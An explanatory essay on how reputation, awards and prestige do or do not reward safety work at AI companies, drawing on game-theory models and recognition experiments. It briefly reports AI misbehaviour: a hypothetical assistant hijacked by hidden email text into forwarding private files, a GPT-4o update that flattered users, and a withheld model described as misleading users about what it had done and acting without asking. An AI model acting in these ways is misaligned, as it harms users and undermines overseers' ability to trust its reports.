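# Reputation as an incentive for safety work in AI companies

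## How reputation can reward or punish safety work

A reputational incentive is a reason to act that comes from how the action will affect other people's opinion of the person or company taking it. Restaurants keep their kitchens clean partly for this reason. Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also depend on what others think of them, as do their employees. Concern for reputation might make these companies and employees either more or less careful about the harm that AI systems can do.

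Safety work is meant to find, prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It includes testing, building safeguards, reporting incidents and alignment research, which aims to make systems behave as people intend. Capabilities work is meant to make systems more able or more useful. Some work does both. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful. A company can therefore earn a reputation for safety through work it had good commercial reasons to do anyway.

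Companies also have safety obligations, which come from their own policies, their public pledges, or the law. For instance, a company might promise to test every new model for certain dangers before release.

Reputation and prestige are related but different. *Reputation and Status* (George, Dahlander and colleagues, 2016), a journal editorial on management research, defines reputation as beliefs about an actor's quality, and status (another word for prestige) as relative professional position or social standing. An engineer can have a reputation for careful testing but little prestige if testing has low status in that company. Of the studies the editorial reviewed, two thirds looked only at the benefits of good standing, and 5 per cent looked at the harm from bad or lost standing.

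### Reputation beside pay, law and conscience

Employers can pay for safety work, legislatures can require it, and courts can make companies pay for harm. Some people will do it without any of these incentives, out of intrinsic motivation, either for its own sake or because they think it is right. Reputation differs from all of these because it needs an audience. An audience can praise or blame conduct that no contract or statute covers. But it reacts only to what it knows or believes, whereas a conscientious employee will report a flaw even if nobody else ever hears of it.

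The idea has an established place in AI governance, the field that studies how companies and governments should steer the technology. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, worried that a race to release first would lead companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like. They set the problem out as a game. Two companies each choose whether to develop carefully. A company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it cuts corners while its rival is careful, and *d* if both cut corners. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be careful, then care pays when

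*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

If the payoffs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 6, 1, 8 and 3, and the rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, then care is worth 3.5 on average and cutting corners is worth 5.5. A company that considers only its own gain therefore cuts corners, although each company would get 6 if both were careful and only 3 if both were careless. Praise for careful companies raises *a* and *b*, and criticism of careless ones lowers *c* and *d*. In this example, the praise and criticism together would have to be worth more than 2 to change the company's decision.

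Askell and colleagues list four kinds of incentive that could support high safety standards: social (such as "valorizing or criticizing certain behaviors"), economic, legal, and AI-specific (such as early access to the newest computing power). They give social incentives a single line and don't estimate their strength. Elsewhere in the paper, they count the loss of reputation after an unsafe release among the ordinary market pressures on a company, and argue that these pressures are probably weaker in AI than in other industries.

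Five years later Delaney and colleagues named reputation, regulation and usefulness as the three corporate incentives for safety research. They reasoned that a good safety reputation probably helps a company attract talented staff and customers, and that safety research lowers the risk of a damaging incident. They also collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39 per cent, dealt with human feedback, which keeps chatbots from offending users and so immediately protects the company's reputation. None dealt with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. This pattern fits a commercial motive as well as it fits a reputational one, since human feedback also improves the product.

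### From a safety act to its consequence

Suppose an AI company is about to launch an assistant that can read and send email. An evaluator, who tests models before release, finds that hidden text in an incoming message can make the assistant forward private files to a stranger. Fixing the flaw delays the launch by two weeks.

For this to improve anyone's reputation in a way that matters, five things have to happen:

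1. The evaluator does the safety act: looks for the flaw, finds it and reports it.
2. Someone else sees it. A manager reads the report, or the company tells the public why the launch is late.
3. That audience credits the act to the evaluator or to the company.
4. The audience judges it to be good work, and not fussiness or incompetence.
5. The judgement has a consequence that the evaluator or the company cares about, such as a promotion or a new contract.

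The evaluator has to expect all this when deciding how hard to look, and doubts about each step add up. If each of the last four steps has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all four happen is only about 24 per cent.

Concern for reputation can stop people from reporting problems. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of firms that tried to improve how they worked, in industries from semiconductors to cars. Engineers at every firm routinely hid serious design problems because they feared how managers would react. At one firm, they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each person overstated progress and hoped that someone else's defects would be discovered first. An evaluator in such a company might not report the email flaw until a fix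 was ready, or might test less thoroughly in the last week.

Outsiders are badly placed to check a company's safety work for themselves. Most testing happens inside the company, and some of it has to stay private, because publishing an account of the email flaw would help attackers. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge directly, and say that some openness about development is critical for reputation to work as an incentive.

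*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models how poor information weakens the incentive. In its game, a developer gains *G* whenever a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs *K*. Users can follow a news outlet that correctly tells safe developers from unsafe ones with probability *q*. A safe developer then earns *qG* − *K* on average and an unsafe one (1 − *q*)*G*, so safety is more profitable only if (2*q* − 1)*G* > *K*. If the outlet is right 90 per cent of the time, safety is worthwhile for the developer if it costs less than 80 per cent of *G*. That limit falls to 20 per cent if the outlet is right 60 per cent of the time, and to zero if it is guessing. Users also have to pay for good information, and once every developer is safe they gain nothing from it. They then have a reason to stop checking,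 which gives developers a reason to cut corners again. The populations are simulated, so the thresholds illustrate a mechanism and don't measure real AI companies. Awards for staff and public safety grades for companies are both meant to address this information problem by making careful conduct easier to see.

Credit for safety work often goes to the wrong people, or to everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the concerns came from the company's researchers but names none of those who raised them. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the public explanation. The company got the public credit, and whether those researchers got any depends on their managers.

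Companies can lose credit for their safety work too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that customers see the reputation of a firm or an industry more easily than the quality of a particular product. Where an industry shares one reputation, a careless company benefits from its rivals' care. The two-week delay would then help the reputation of AI assistants in general, including one from a competitor that never looked for the flaw.

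**Judging safety work.** OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI knew about the warning and who had raised it, but gave more weight to the automated tests, which looked good, and to a small trial in which users seemed to like the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after launch. The company has since promised to block launches on the basis of such qualitative warnings, even when the metrics look good. Metrics have another weakness, known as Goodhart's law: they tend to stop tracking what they are meant to measure once people gain by scoring well on them.

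Approval is a weak incentive if it has no consequences. A manager may thank the evaluator and then promote the engineer who worked through the weekend to rescue the launch. Repenning and Sterman found that most organizations rewarded last-minute rescues over work that would have made them unnecessary, and one project leader attributed their own promotion to such rescues. Over time, people promoted this way fill the senior posts and favor others like themselves.

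Something similar can happen between companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it is not paid for the full benefit. The paper covers profit, not esteem, but the supplier could miss out on esteem in the same way if users thank the maker of an email product and have never heard of the company that fixed the language model inside it.

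### Why prevention earns so little credit

Suppose that the engineers fix the email flaw and the assistant launches safely. No files leak and no customer complains, so the evaluator's success looks the same as if there had never been any danger. To value the report properly, an audience would have to compare this outcome with what would have happened if the launch had gone ahead on time, which nobody can observe. Attackers might have stolen from thousands of users, or they might never have found the flaw. The delay is easier to see, because the launch date was in everyone's calendar, the sales team has to call its customers, and a rival may release something in the meantime.

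The GPT-4o testers who had doubts about the update were publicly vindicated because OpenAI overruled them and the harm appeared. If the company had listened, they might have been remembered as the people who blocked a popular update on a hunch.

The title of Repenning and Sterman's article, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened," came from an engineer at a car company. They explain the pattern by the delay between skipping work and seeing the harm. A team that skips maintenance gets more done this week, but the problems appear months later, when the cause is hard to trace. Managers tend to look for causes close at hand, so they credit whoever was working hardest and blame whoever was nearest to the problem. The evidence is case studies and interviews, which cannot show how common the pattern is, and none of the firms was an AI company. But the same delay exists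 in software. One of the article's examples is a programmer who skips documentation to finish on time and runs into trouble only later, when bugs turn up.

Politics provides a larger sample. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster. On average, they did not respond to spending on preparedness, although a dollar of it prevented more than seven dollars of damage within one election cycle and about fifteen in the long run. Healy and Malhotra suggest possible reasons, including that preparedness is hard to see, that its benefits may arrive after the president has left office, and that nobody can observe what the disaster would have done without it. They did not set out to test which of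 these matters most.

Other evidence suggests the problem is that people don't notice prevention or don't know whom to credit for it. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research from 2022, reports that voters want preparedness more than legislators assume. Both findings can hold if people value prevention but do not know who provided it. That would be fairly good news for the evaluator, because managers are a much smaller audience than an electorate and can read the report, reproduce the flaw and see how bad it was.

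When a company holds back a model for safety reasons, outsiders notice the delay most easily. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex jobs on its own. Holding it back therefore meant giving up improvements that anyone could understand. But the model also tended to mislead users about what it had done and to continue without asking. When OpenAI delayed a different model in July 2025 for more safety tests, Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* said in its first sentence that the company was struggling with competition.

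A company that explains itself can still win approval. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes several academics who welcomed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news, but added that outsiders need a way to learn how such decisions are made, and that independent oversight is necessary. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. If most people came to share Baronchelli's view, companies would earn no praise for holding back an unsafe model, and reputation would only punish those that released one.

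### Staff, companies and their audiences

The evaluator and the company have separate reputations with different people. Managers decide the evaluator's pay and next job. Colleagues, some of whom have just lost two weeks, decide whether to take the evaluator's next warning seriously. Researchers elsewhere may admire the discovery, but only if the company lets the evaluator publish it. The company's possible recruits may prefer a careful employer. Its customers wanted the product on the promised date, but they also want their files to stay private. Its investors see revenue arrive late. Journalists see either a responsible decision or a stumble. Government officials may take the episode as a sign that voluntary testing works, or as proof that the systems are dangerous enough to regulate.

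A good reputation with one of these audiences may help little with another. George and colleagues describe a study of contemporary artists, who need the good opinion of both commercial galleries and museums. Galleries care more about profit and museums about artistic quality, and a reputation with one had systematically different effects from a reputation with the other. Similarly, an evaluator whom researchers admire for finding flaws could be known among product managers for causing delays.

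The evaluator's interests can also conflict with the company's. If the evaluator publishes a careful account of the email flaw after the fix, other laboratories may respond with invitations and job offers. But customers would also learn that the company nearly shipped a product that gave away their files. The company might prefer to announce only a short delay "for quality reasons", which would protect its reputation but deny the evaluator public credit for the work.

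Companies have some power to settle such conflicts in their own favour. OpenAI's contracts once barred departing employees from disparaging the company. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recount that OpenAI removed the clauses in 2024, after the news site Vox exposed them. Until then, former employees who criticised its practices risked breaking a contract, and recruits, customers and officials had to judge the company without hearing from some of the people who knew it best.

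## Awards and praise for individual staff

A company could give the evaluator who found the email flaw an award at a staff meeting. Colleagues would then learn who wrote the report and that senior people think well of it. A symbolic award is a public honour with little or no money attached, so it costs the company little. Economists have run many experiments on whether such honours make people work harder, but most involved simpler jobs than testing AI systems.

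Gallus, Campbell and Gneezy's (2025) review of this research, *Awards*, distinguishes awards from ordinary praise. A manager can easily praise anybody in private, but an award has criteria and an audience. Giving it to a poor candidate damages the giver's reputation, so the winner has more reason to take it seriously.

Awards are most informative when other people cannot judge the work for themselves. Gallus and colleagues give the example of the Légion d'honneur, which Napoleon created, on one account, because bravery was harder to observe in a mass army than in a small raid. Safety testing has the same problem even inside a company, where few product managers could tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Winners may also learn from an award how good their work is. An evaluator who finds no flaws in a model may not know whether the model is safe or the tests were poor, and recognition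 from experts who have read the work would reduce that doubt.

### How money can weaken the effect

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model how people decide whether to do something that helps others at a cost to themselves. Applied to the evaluator, the model has a person choosing an amount of effort, *a*, that gives the largest value of

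(*v* + *my*)*a* − *C*(*a*) + *x*[*g*E(*v*) − *h*E(*m*)].

Here *v* is the intrinsic value of the work to the evaluator, *y* is the material reward per unit of effort, *m* is how much the evaluator cares about money, and *C*(*a*) is the time and tiredness the effort involves. The remaining terms are the image payoff. E(*v*) and E(*m*) are the audience's estimates of *v* and *m* after seeing the effort and reward. The evaluator wants to look caring, with strength *g*, and not greedy, with strength *h*. Visibility, *x*, multiplies both of these concerns. It is zero if nobody is watching and grows with the size and importance of the audience.

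The audience can see how hard the evaluator works but not why. Without a reward, hard work is good evidence of caring about safety. If the evaluator gets a bonus for every flaw found, they might care about safety or might just want the money. Suppose that concern for safety (*v*) and desire for money (*m*) are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally from person to person. If the reward has size *y*, the audience attributes a share 1/(1 + *y*²) of any extra motivation to caring about safety. That share is 1 when there is no reward, one half when *y* is 1, and one fifth when *y* is 2.

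A made-up example shows how this can reduce effort. Let effort cost *a*²/2, and ignore the fear of looking greedy by setting *h* to zero. The evaluator's best choice is then

*a* = *v* + *my* + *xg*/(1 + *y*²).

Suppose an evaluator has *v* = 2, *m* = 0.5 and, when the work is public, *xg* = 4. Without a reward, effort on public work is 6. A reward of 1 lowers it to 4.5, because the money adds 0.5 but the weaker image subtracts 2. Effort returns to 6 only when the reward reaches almost 8. In private, where *x* is zero, the same reward of 1 raises effort from 2 to 2.5.

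Gallus and colleagues cite two studies that fit this prediction. Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) found that people did more good when others could see them, but that adding money weakened the effect. Lourenço (2016) offered 352 part-time sales representatives a certificate, a bonus of $10 to $30, or both. The certificate and the bonus each raised sales, but their effects partly cancelled out when combined. At an AI company, paying an evaluator a bonus for each flaw found could make colleagues who have just lost two weeks to a delay suspect that the evaluator raised the alarm for the money. However, Gallus and colleagues think that a large sum can help establish a new award, as it probably did for the Nobel Prize.

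Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who differ in how much they want to be admired. An audience may then suspect that someone who does good in public wants attention, even if no money is involved. Being watched can also change how people see their own motives. In a 2012 experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, restaurant diners paid more when they put the money in a sealed envelope than when they handed it to the owner. Gallus and colleagues suggest that diners who paid in front of the owner felt they had to pay, so they could not see the payment as a sign of their own generosity.

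### Experiments in which recognition helped

For *Getting More Work for Nothing?* (2010), Kosfeld and Neckermann hired 150 students for a short data-entry job with an international non-governmental organisation. They told some that the best performance would earn a congratulatory card. The card had no material value, but the students who could win it produced about 12 per cent more on average than the others.

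Bradler, Dur and colleagues (2014) tested surprise thank-you cards in *Employee Recognition and Performance*. They hired 363 people, mainly students, to spend three hours entering survey answers for a German research institute. Everyone received a flat 25 euros in advance and worked in a group of up to eight, with no supervisor in the room. After two hours, an assistant came in to say that the data were arriving safely. In some sessions, the assistant also handed out thank-you cards signed by the institute's president. Depending on the session, the cards went to everyone, the three most productive workers or only the most productive one.

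Compared with sessions without cards, output in the last hour was 5.2 per cent higher when everyone got a card, 7.3 per cent higher when three people did, and 5.6 per cent higher when only one did. The advantage of honouring three people over the other two schemes was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from people who did not get a card. When three workers got cards, the others raised their output by about 10 per cent. The winners' output rose by 3.3 per cent, which could have been chance.

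Bradler and colleagues think the workers without cards realised they were below the group's norm and tried to catch up. That cannot explain the gain when everyone got a card, so they suggest people also work harder to return a kindness. The error rate barely changed, but at 1.5 per cent it had little room to fall.

The same team also tried promising cards to the best three workers, as Kosfeld and Neckermann had promised one for the best performance, but found no effect, so it is uncertain how reliably the promise of a card raises output. In another version, winners who got money along with the card worked harder afterwards, which is evidence against a general rule that money makes recognition less effective.

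Both experiments measured a few hours' work. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) followed new volunteer editors for more than a year on the German-language Wikipedia, which was struggling to keep them. Each month for eleven months, Gallus removed vandals and advertisers from the pool of newcomers, then picked 150 of the rest at random to receive an award. The winners received an "Edelweiss with Star" on their personal discussion pages, and their pseudonyms appeared on an official list. The analysis covered 4,007 newcomers.

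In the month after the award, 42 per cent of the winners were active, compared with 35 per cent of the other newcomers. If only edits to articles are counted, the figures were 36 and 32 per cent. The share still active was three to five percentage points higher among winners in each of the next four quarters, a significant difference, but by the fifth quarter the difference was no longer significant. Winners were also more likely to do unglamorous work such as discussing articles and rules with other editors (19 per cent compared with 13 in the first month).

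Career ambition can hardly explain this, since most editors use pseudonyms. Gallus suggests that the winners came to see themselves as part of the community, but also lists other possible reasons, including status, recognition and knowing that somebody was evaluating their work. Some winners later received higher awards, which may have prolonged the effect. Gallus also warns against relying too much on one surprising result. If only one in twenty ideas of this kind were true, a statistically significant finding like this one would be right only about half the time.

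Keeping people matters to safety teams too. A new evaluator deciding whether to stay in testing or move to product work is in a position somewhat like a new editor's. But the evaluator also has a salary and a manager to consider, and a small digital badge may matter little by comparison.

Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack's *No Margin, No Mission?* (2014) tested recognition in paid work with a public purpose. The experiment involved 771 hairdressers and barbers in Zambia who sold condoms to their customers. Some earned a small or a large payment for each sale. Others earned stars on a display in the shop and could also earn a certificate and a ceremony. Gallus and colleagues report that the stars raised sales. Stars and money both worked better on participants who cared more about helping others.

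Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) gave 413 students a data-entry task, which they presented as more meaningful to some than to others. Recognition substantially raised performance only among students who saw little meaning in the task, whereas money raised it equally in both groups. The researchers suggest that meaning and recognition may motivate people in the same way, so that someone who already has one is motivated less by the other.

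If so, an award would do little to motivate a safety researcher who is already convinced that the work is important. It might do more for an engineer who finds the required tests tedious. The results from Zambia suggest the reverse, that dedicated researchers would respond most. The studies' results may differ because the stylists were already committed to helping people, whereas the students' only reason to care about a task of a few hours was what the experimenters had told them.

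### Attendance awards that reduced attendance

Awards can also do harm. In *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, Robinson, Gallus and colleagues ran an experiment with 15,329 Californian pupils in grades 6 to 12 who had attended school every day in at least one month of the autumn. In late January 2016, a third of them received a letter promising a certificate for perfect attendance in February, another third received a surprise certificate for their perfect month in the autumn, and the rest received nothing.

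The promise made no difference to attendance in February, but the surprise certificate reduced it. Pupils who received one missed about 8 per cent more days than those who received nothing, a difference of 0.06 of a day each. In March, after the offer had ended, the pupils who had received the promise missed about 9 per cent more days than the comparison group. Robinson and colleagues had not planned the March analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence. They had expected both awards to help. In a survey of 307 teachers and school leaders, only about 2 per cent expected the surprise certificate to reduce attendance.

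To find out why, the researchers asked 311 young adults to imagine being one of the pupils. Of those who imagined receiving the surprise certificate, 93 per cent thought they had missed less school than their classmates, compared with 65 per cent of those who imagined the promise and 38 per cent of those who imagined neither. Those who imagined the certificate also thought the school had expected less of them. Robinson and colleagues conclude that real pupils may have taken the certificate as permission to miss a day. Imagined reactions from adults are only indirect evidence, but the field results offer some support, as the harm was greatest among pupils with poor academic results. For them, school was probably more of a burden and a certificate more of a surprise.

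The Wikipedia award and the school certificate both came as a surprise and honoured past behaviour, yet the editors kept contributing while the pupils missed more school. Several differences might explain this. School attendance is a duty, so a prize for it can make it look optional, whereas editing Wikipedia is already voluntary. Attendance also shows little about a person's ability. The editors could aim for higher levels of the award, while the schools wrote that they would not offer theirs again that year. The size of the audience seems to have mattered less, since mentioning in some letters that the principal and superintendent would hear of the award did not significantly change the results.

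The two experiments differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The first difference is the most worrying for safety obligations. If an AI company gives certificates for completing tests that its policy requires, staff may conclude that most teams skip those tests. An award for an unusually difficult discovery is less likely to give that impression.

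Recognition for required work sometimes succeeds. In an experiment included in the 2025 review, Gauri and colleagues (2021) tried to improve record-keeping at 140 health facilities in two Nigerian states. Good records earned stars on a public certificate, and staff could also win a photograph and a handshake with a senior health official at a ceremony. Record-keeping improved in one state and did not change in the other, although staff in both did the same tasks.

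### Rewards that inform and rewards that control

Psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory is another explanation of why similar rewards can have opposite effects. In their account, people enjoy work more when they feel competent and free to choose. A reward strengthens intrinsic motivation if people learn from it that they have done something well (an "informational" reward), and weakens it if they experience the reward as pressure (a "controlling" one).

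The same award could be informational or controlling, depending on how it is presented. It is informational if the head of research tells the evaluator, "Your report changed how we test every product that reads email." An announcement that only people who file ten reports this quarter can win would probably feel controlling.

In a 1973 experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a "Good Player" award for playing with magic markers. Those children later chose to spend less time with the markers, but children who received the award as a surprise did not lose interest. The usual interpretation is that the children who expected the award came to see playing as something they did for a prize.

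The school experiment fits this pattern less well. Pupils did not know about the surprise certificate during the autumn, so it could not have put pressure on them then, yet their attendance fell once they had it. Learning that they have already done more than enough can evidently discourage people. A company that gives surprise awards to avoid pressure still has to consider what its staff will infer from them.

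Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, apply the theory to people who build AI systems. They are interested in developers who explain and justify their decisions before anyone asks, for instance by documenting why they chose a particular set of training data. Their model has five propositions:

1. Rewards for accountable behaviour make developers feel more competent.
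2. Sanctions make developers feel less competent.
3. Rewards make developers feel more autonomous, provided that they do not feel pressured.
4. Sanctions make developers feel less autonomous.
5. The intrinsic motivation that comes from feeling competent and autonomous leads to more accountable behaviour.

Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of sanctions in AI accountability, such as public criticism and fines. They suggest bug bounties as a promising reward. These are payments that security teams already offer to people who find and report flaws. They planned to test their model by giving AI developers imaginary scenarios with and without rewards and sanctions. The 2024 paper presents the propositions and the plan but no experimental results.

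Bounties are hard to reconcile with the third proposition. A bounty pays for a specific result, so developers may well experience it as controlling. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, it would also make their motives harder to infer. A company may care more about having good records than about whether developers enjoy keeping them. Fear of a sanction could produce thorough documentation from people who dislike writing it, though they may write it to protect themselves and leave out anything embarrassing. A scenario experiment would show only what developers expect to do, and almost all the educators in Robinson and colleagues' survey were wrong about how pupils would react.

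### From data entry to safety research

Gallus and colleagues collected 37 studies of awards from economics, management and related fields. They classed 26 as showing positive effects, seven as negative and four as mixed. This suggests awards help more often than they harm, but it does not give an average effect. The count gives a one-hour experiment the same weight as a study of whole careers, and studies that find no effect are often harder to publish.

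Most of the experiments above also measured something easy to count, such as correct data entries or pupils' attendance. A safety researcher can spend six months on a method that fails, or test a model thoroughly and find no flaws because there are none. Both results are useful, but neither looks like an achievement. The workers without cards in Bradler and colleagues' experiment could catch up by typing faster, but an evaluator who misses out on an award cannot find more flaws at will. The evaluator may file more trivial reports instead, much as workers at an industrial laundry gamed an attendance award.

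The closest evidence comes from skilled work. Gallus and other researchers (2020) ran an experiment with 11,192 NASA employees to encourage them to use a new platform for sharing ideas. The chance to earn an official letter praising their skills to management made employees more active on the platform, but recognition in front of local colleagues or other users did not. The letter probably worked because staff took it as a sign that management approved of the platform and valued their contributions. An award for safety work might be useful for the same reason, especially where engineers doubt that their managers want to hear about problems. However, more activity on a platform does not necessarily mean better ideas.

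Recognition may also help people to speak up. Gallus and Heikensten (2020) gave awards for mathematical performance to some of the 378 students in a laboratory experiment, then measured how willing the students were to share ideas with a group. Awards made the most able students more confident, but closed the gap between women's and men's contributions only when they were given at a public ceremony. The students had only a laboratory task at stake, whereas an evaluator who asks for a delay is disagreeing with people who may influence the evaluator's next promotion.

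Neckermann and Frey (2013) asked 54 working researchers how willing they would be to share knowledge under various hypothetical award schemes. Adding a ceremony raised their stated willingness as much as increasing the prize from nothing to $1,000. This evidence, too, is based on what people said they would do.

Studies differ on whether researchers become more or less productive after winning a major award. Borjas and Doran (2015) found that winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, became less productive than contenders who did not win, partly because they began to explore unfamiliar subjects. In economics, Chan and colleagues (2014) found that winners of the John Bates Clark Medal went on to publish more than a comparison group. A safety researcher who moved into a new field after an award might make a valuable discovery there, but someone else would have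 to take over their old work.

Peer review, in which scientists check each other's papers before publication, is perhaps the best comparison for safety evaluation. It takes expertise and patience, and reviewers get little public credit. Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 711 winners of an award for reviewers and 762 similar non-winners. After the award, winners reviewed about four fewer manuscripts on average. The winners were not chosen at random, so some may have been slowing down after an unusually busy period. The researchers compared changes in both groups over time, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

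A fall in output matters less if the award improves other work. In *Awards at Work*, Neckermann, Cueni and Frey (2012) studied 155 call-centre employees, some of whom won a certificate and a 150-dollar bonus for voluntary help such as filling in for colleagues. The winners then did better at their ordinary calls, which the award did not cover. The improvement was brief, came mainly from weaker performers, and was much larger after a first award than after later ones. This suggests that managers could reward work that is hard to count, such as helping colleagues to test a model, without necessarily drawing effort away from everything else. The larger effect of first awards is also a reason to spread them among different people.

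### Testing awards inside an AI company

A company could find out more by running its own experiment. Choosing recipients at random is the hardest part to arrange, since awards are supposed to go to the best candidates. Gallus was able to do it at Wikipedia because everyone in the pool deserved the award and nobody could identify those who had missed out. In an AI company, a panel of respected researchers could read the safety reports each quarter and list those that met a high standard. A lottery would then decide which of the listed reports received an award.

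The panel should judge how carefully people worked and how well they explained the evidence, whatever they found. Otherwise a thorough evaluator whose model turned out to be safe could never win. Awards just for completing required tests would risk repeating the schools' mistake.

Employees talk to each other more than new Wikipedia editors do, and would soon notice that some good reports had gone unrewarded. The company could reduce this problem by choosing whole teams or offices at random, so that everyone in one place worked under the same scheme. It could also tell staff about the lottery, which would be more honest, but an award that depends partly on luck might mean less to its winners.

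Four versions would separate the main explanations:

| Version | What staff receive | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Nothing new | How people work without the scheme |
| Private thanks | A detailed note from an expert | Whether information about good work is enough |
| Public award | The same note, read out to colleagues | Whether an audience adds anything |
| Public award with bonus | The public award plus money | Whether money strengthens or weakens the effect |

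People can write more reports without making anything safer, so the company would need to measure more than the number of reports. It could plant known flaws in test versions of its models and record how many the evaluators found, how long they took and whether they reported them promptly. Outside experts could rate the reports without knowing which version of the scheme each writer was in. The company should also check whether people neglected work that could not win an award, such as documentation, and whether they were still doing safety work a year later. It would need to keep measuring after the awards stopped, since the promised certificates in California appeared to do harm only in the month after the offer ended.

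The small number of safety staff would be a serious obstacle to a trial. With the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a trial would need about 110 people in each group to detect an effect as large as the one Bradler and colleagues found with three cards. It would need about 750 in each to detect a rise in retention from 35 to 42 per cent, as at Wikipedia. The numbers would be higher if the company assigned whole teams rather than individuals, because people who work together tend to behave alike. Several companies could run the same trial and combine their results, or one company could include the many engineers who test models as a small part of another job.

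## Which work earns prestige inside AI companies

Most people's standing at work depends more on promotions, job offers and what colleagues think of them than on awards, which few people win. A new employee at an AI company soon learns whose projects the chief executive mentions and whose requests for computing power succeed. These signs may influence whether the employee goes into safety work.

### How employers judge ability

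The standard economic account of career reputation is Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, written in 1982 and republished in 1999. Holmström showed that Eugene Fama was only partly right in arguing that the job market makes managers work hard even without bonuses, by punishing those who don't.

In Holmström's model, a worker's output is

*y* = *η* + *a* + *ε*,

where *η* is ability, *a* is effort and *ε* is luck. Employers see only the total. The worker's current wage is fixed, so working harder brings no immediate reward. But good results now make employers think the worker is able, and they offer higher wages later. If ability varies between people by an amount *V* and luck varies by an amount *N* (both measured as variances), employers credit ability with a share *V*/(*V* + *N*) of any unexpectedly good result. The share is one half if luck varies as much as ability, and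 one quarter if luck varies three times as much. The smaller the share, the less reason there is to work hard.

Employers know that people work hard to impress them, and take this into account when judging ability. Workers still have to make the effort, because anyone who eased off would look less able than they are. The incentive weakens over a career as employers become surer of a person's ability, so it should affect new staff most.

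Suppose an engineer can spend the next six months either helping to launch an AI model or searching it for dangerous failures. Half the company's engineers are highly skilled, but managers do not know which half. A skilled engineer's part of a launch goes well 90 per cent of the time, and anyone else's 50 per cent. The model has a 30 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, which a skilled engineer would find 80 per cent of the time and anyone else 40 per cent. With these invented numbers, a manager can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out after each result how likely it is that the engineer is skilled.

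| Result | Chance of this result | Manager's estimate that the engineer is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Launch goes well | 70% | 64% |
| Launch goes badly | 30% | 17% |
| Search finds a flaw | 18% | 67% |
| Search finds nothing | 82% | 46% |

Finding a flaw impresses the manager slightly more than a good launch does, but the search usually finds nothing, and then the manager's estimate barely moves from the original 50 per cent. If working late raises the engineer's chance of success by ten percentage points in either job, it adds nearly 5 points to the manager's estimate on average for the launch. In the search, the extra work helps only if there is a flaw to find, so it adds about 0.6 of a point. Extra effort therefore helps the engineer's reputation about eight times as much on the launch as in the search.

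Engineers who are unsure of their own ability can expect the same average reputation from a launch as from a search, because a launch can also go badly, and those who dread a public failure may prefer the search. But engineers who know they are skilled can expect the manager's estimate to average 60 per cent after a launch and only 51 per cent after a search. For those who know they are not skilled, the averages are 40 and 49 per cent. Skilled engineers therefore have a reason to join launches, and less skilled ones have a reason to choose work that reveals less about them. If managers notice this, they may treat an interest in testing as a bad sign, which would drive away more of the skilled engineers. This last step goes beyond Holmström's basic model, in which workers know no more about their ability than employers do.

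Better information would change the result. If managers planted a known flaw in the AI model, their estimate of an engineer who missed it would fall to 25 per cent, and working late would be worth about 4 points, almost as much as on the launch. Managers could also read an account of what the engineer tried and judge the method. Credit for a launch may also be harder to assign than the example assumes, because hundreds of people can contribute to one, while a single person may find an important flaw.

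### What staff say about their companies

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has published video interviews with current and former AI company staff on frominside.ai. Reuters reported in September 2026 that staff in the series said the companies celebrate people who build models more than people who urge caution.

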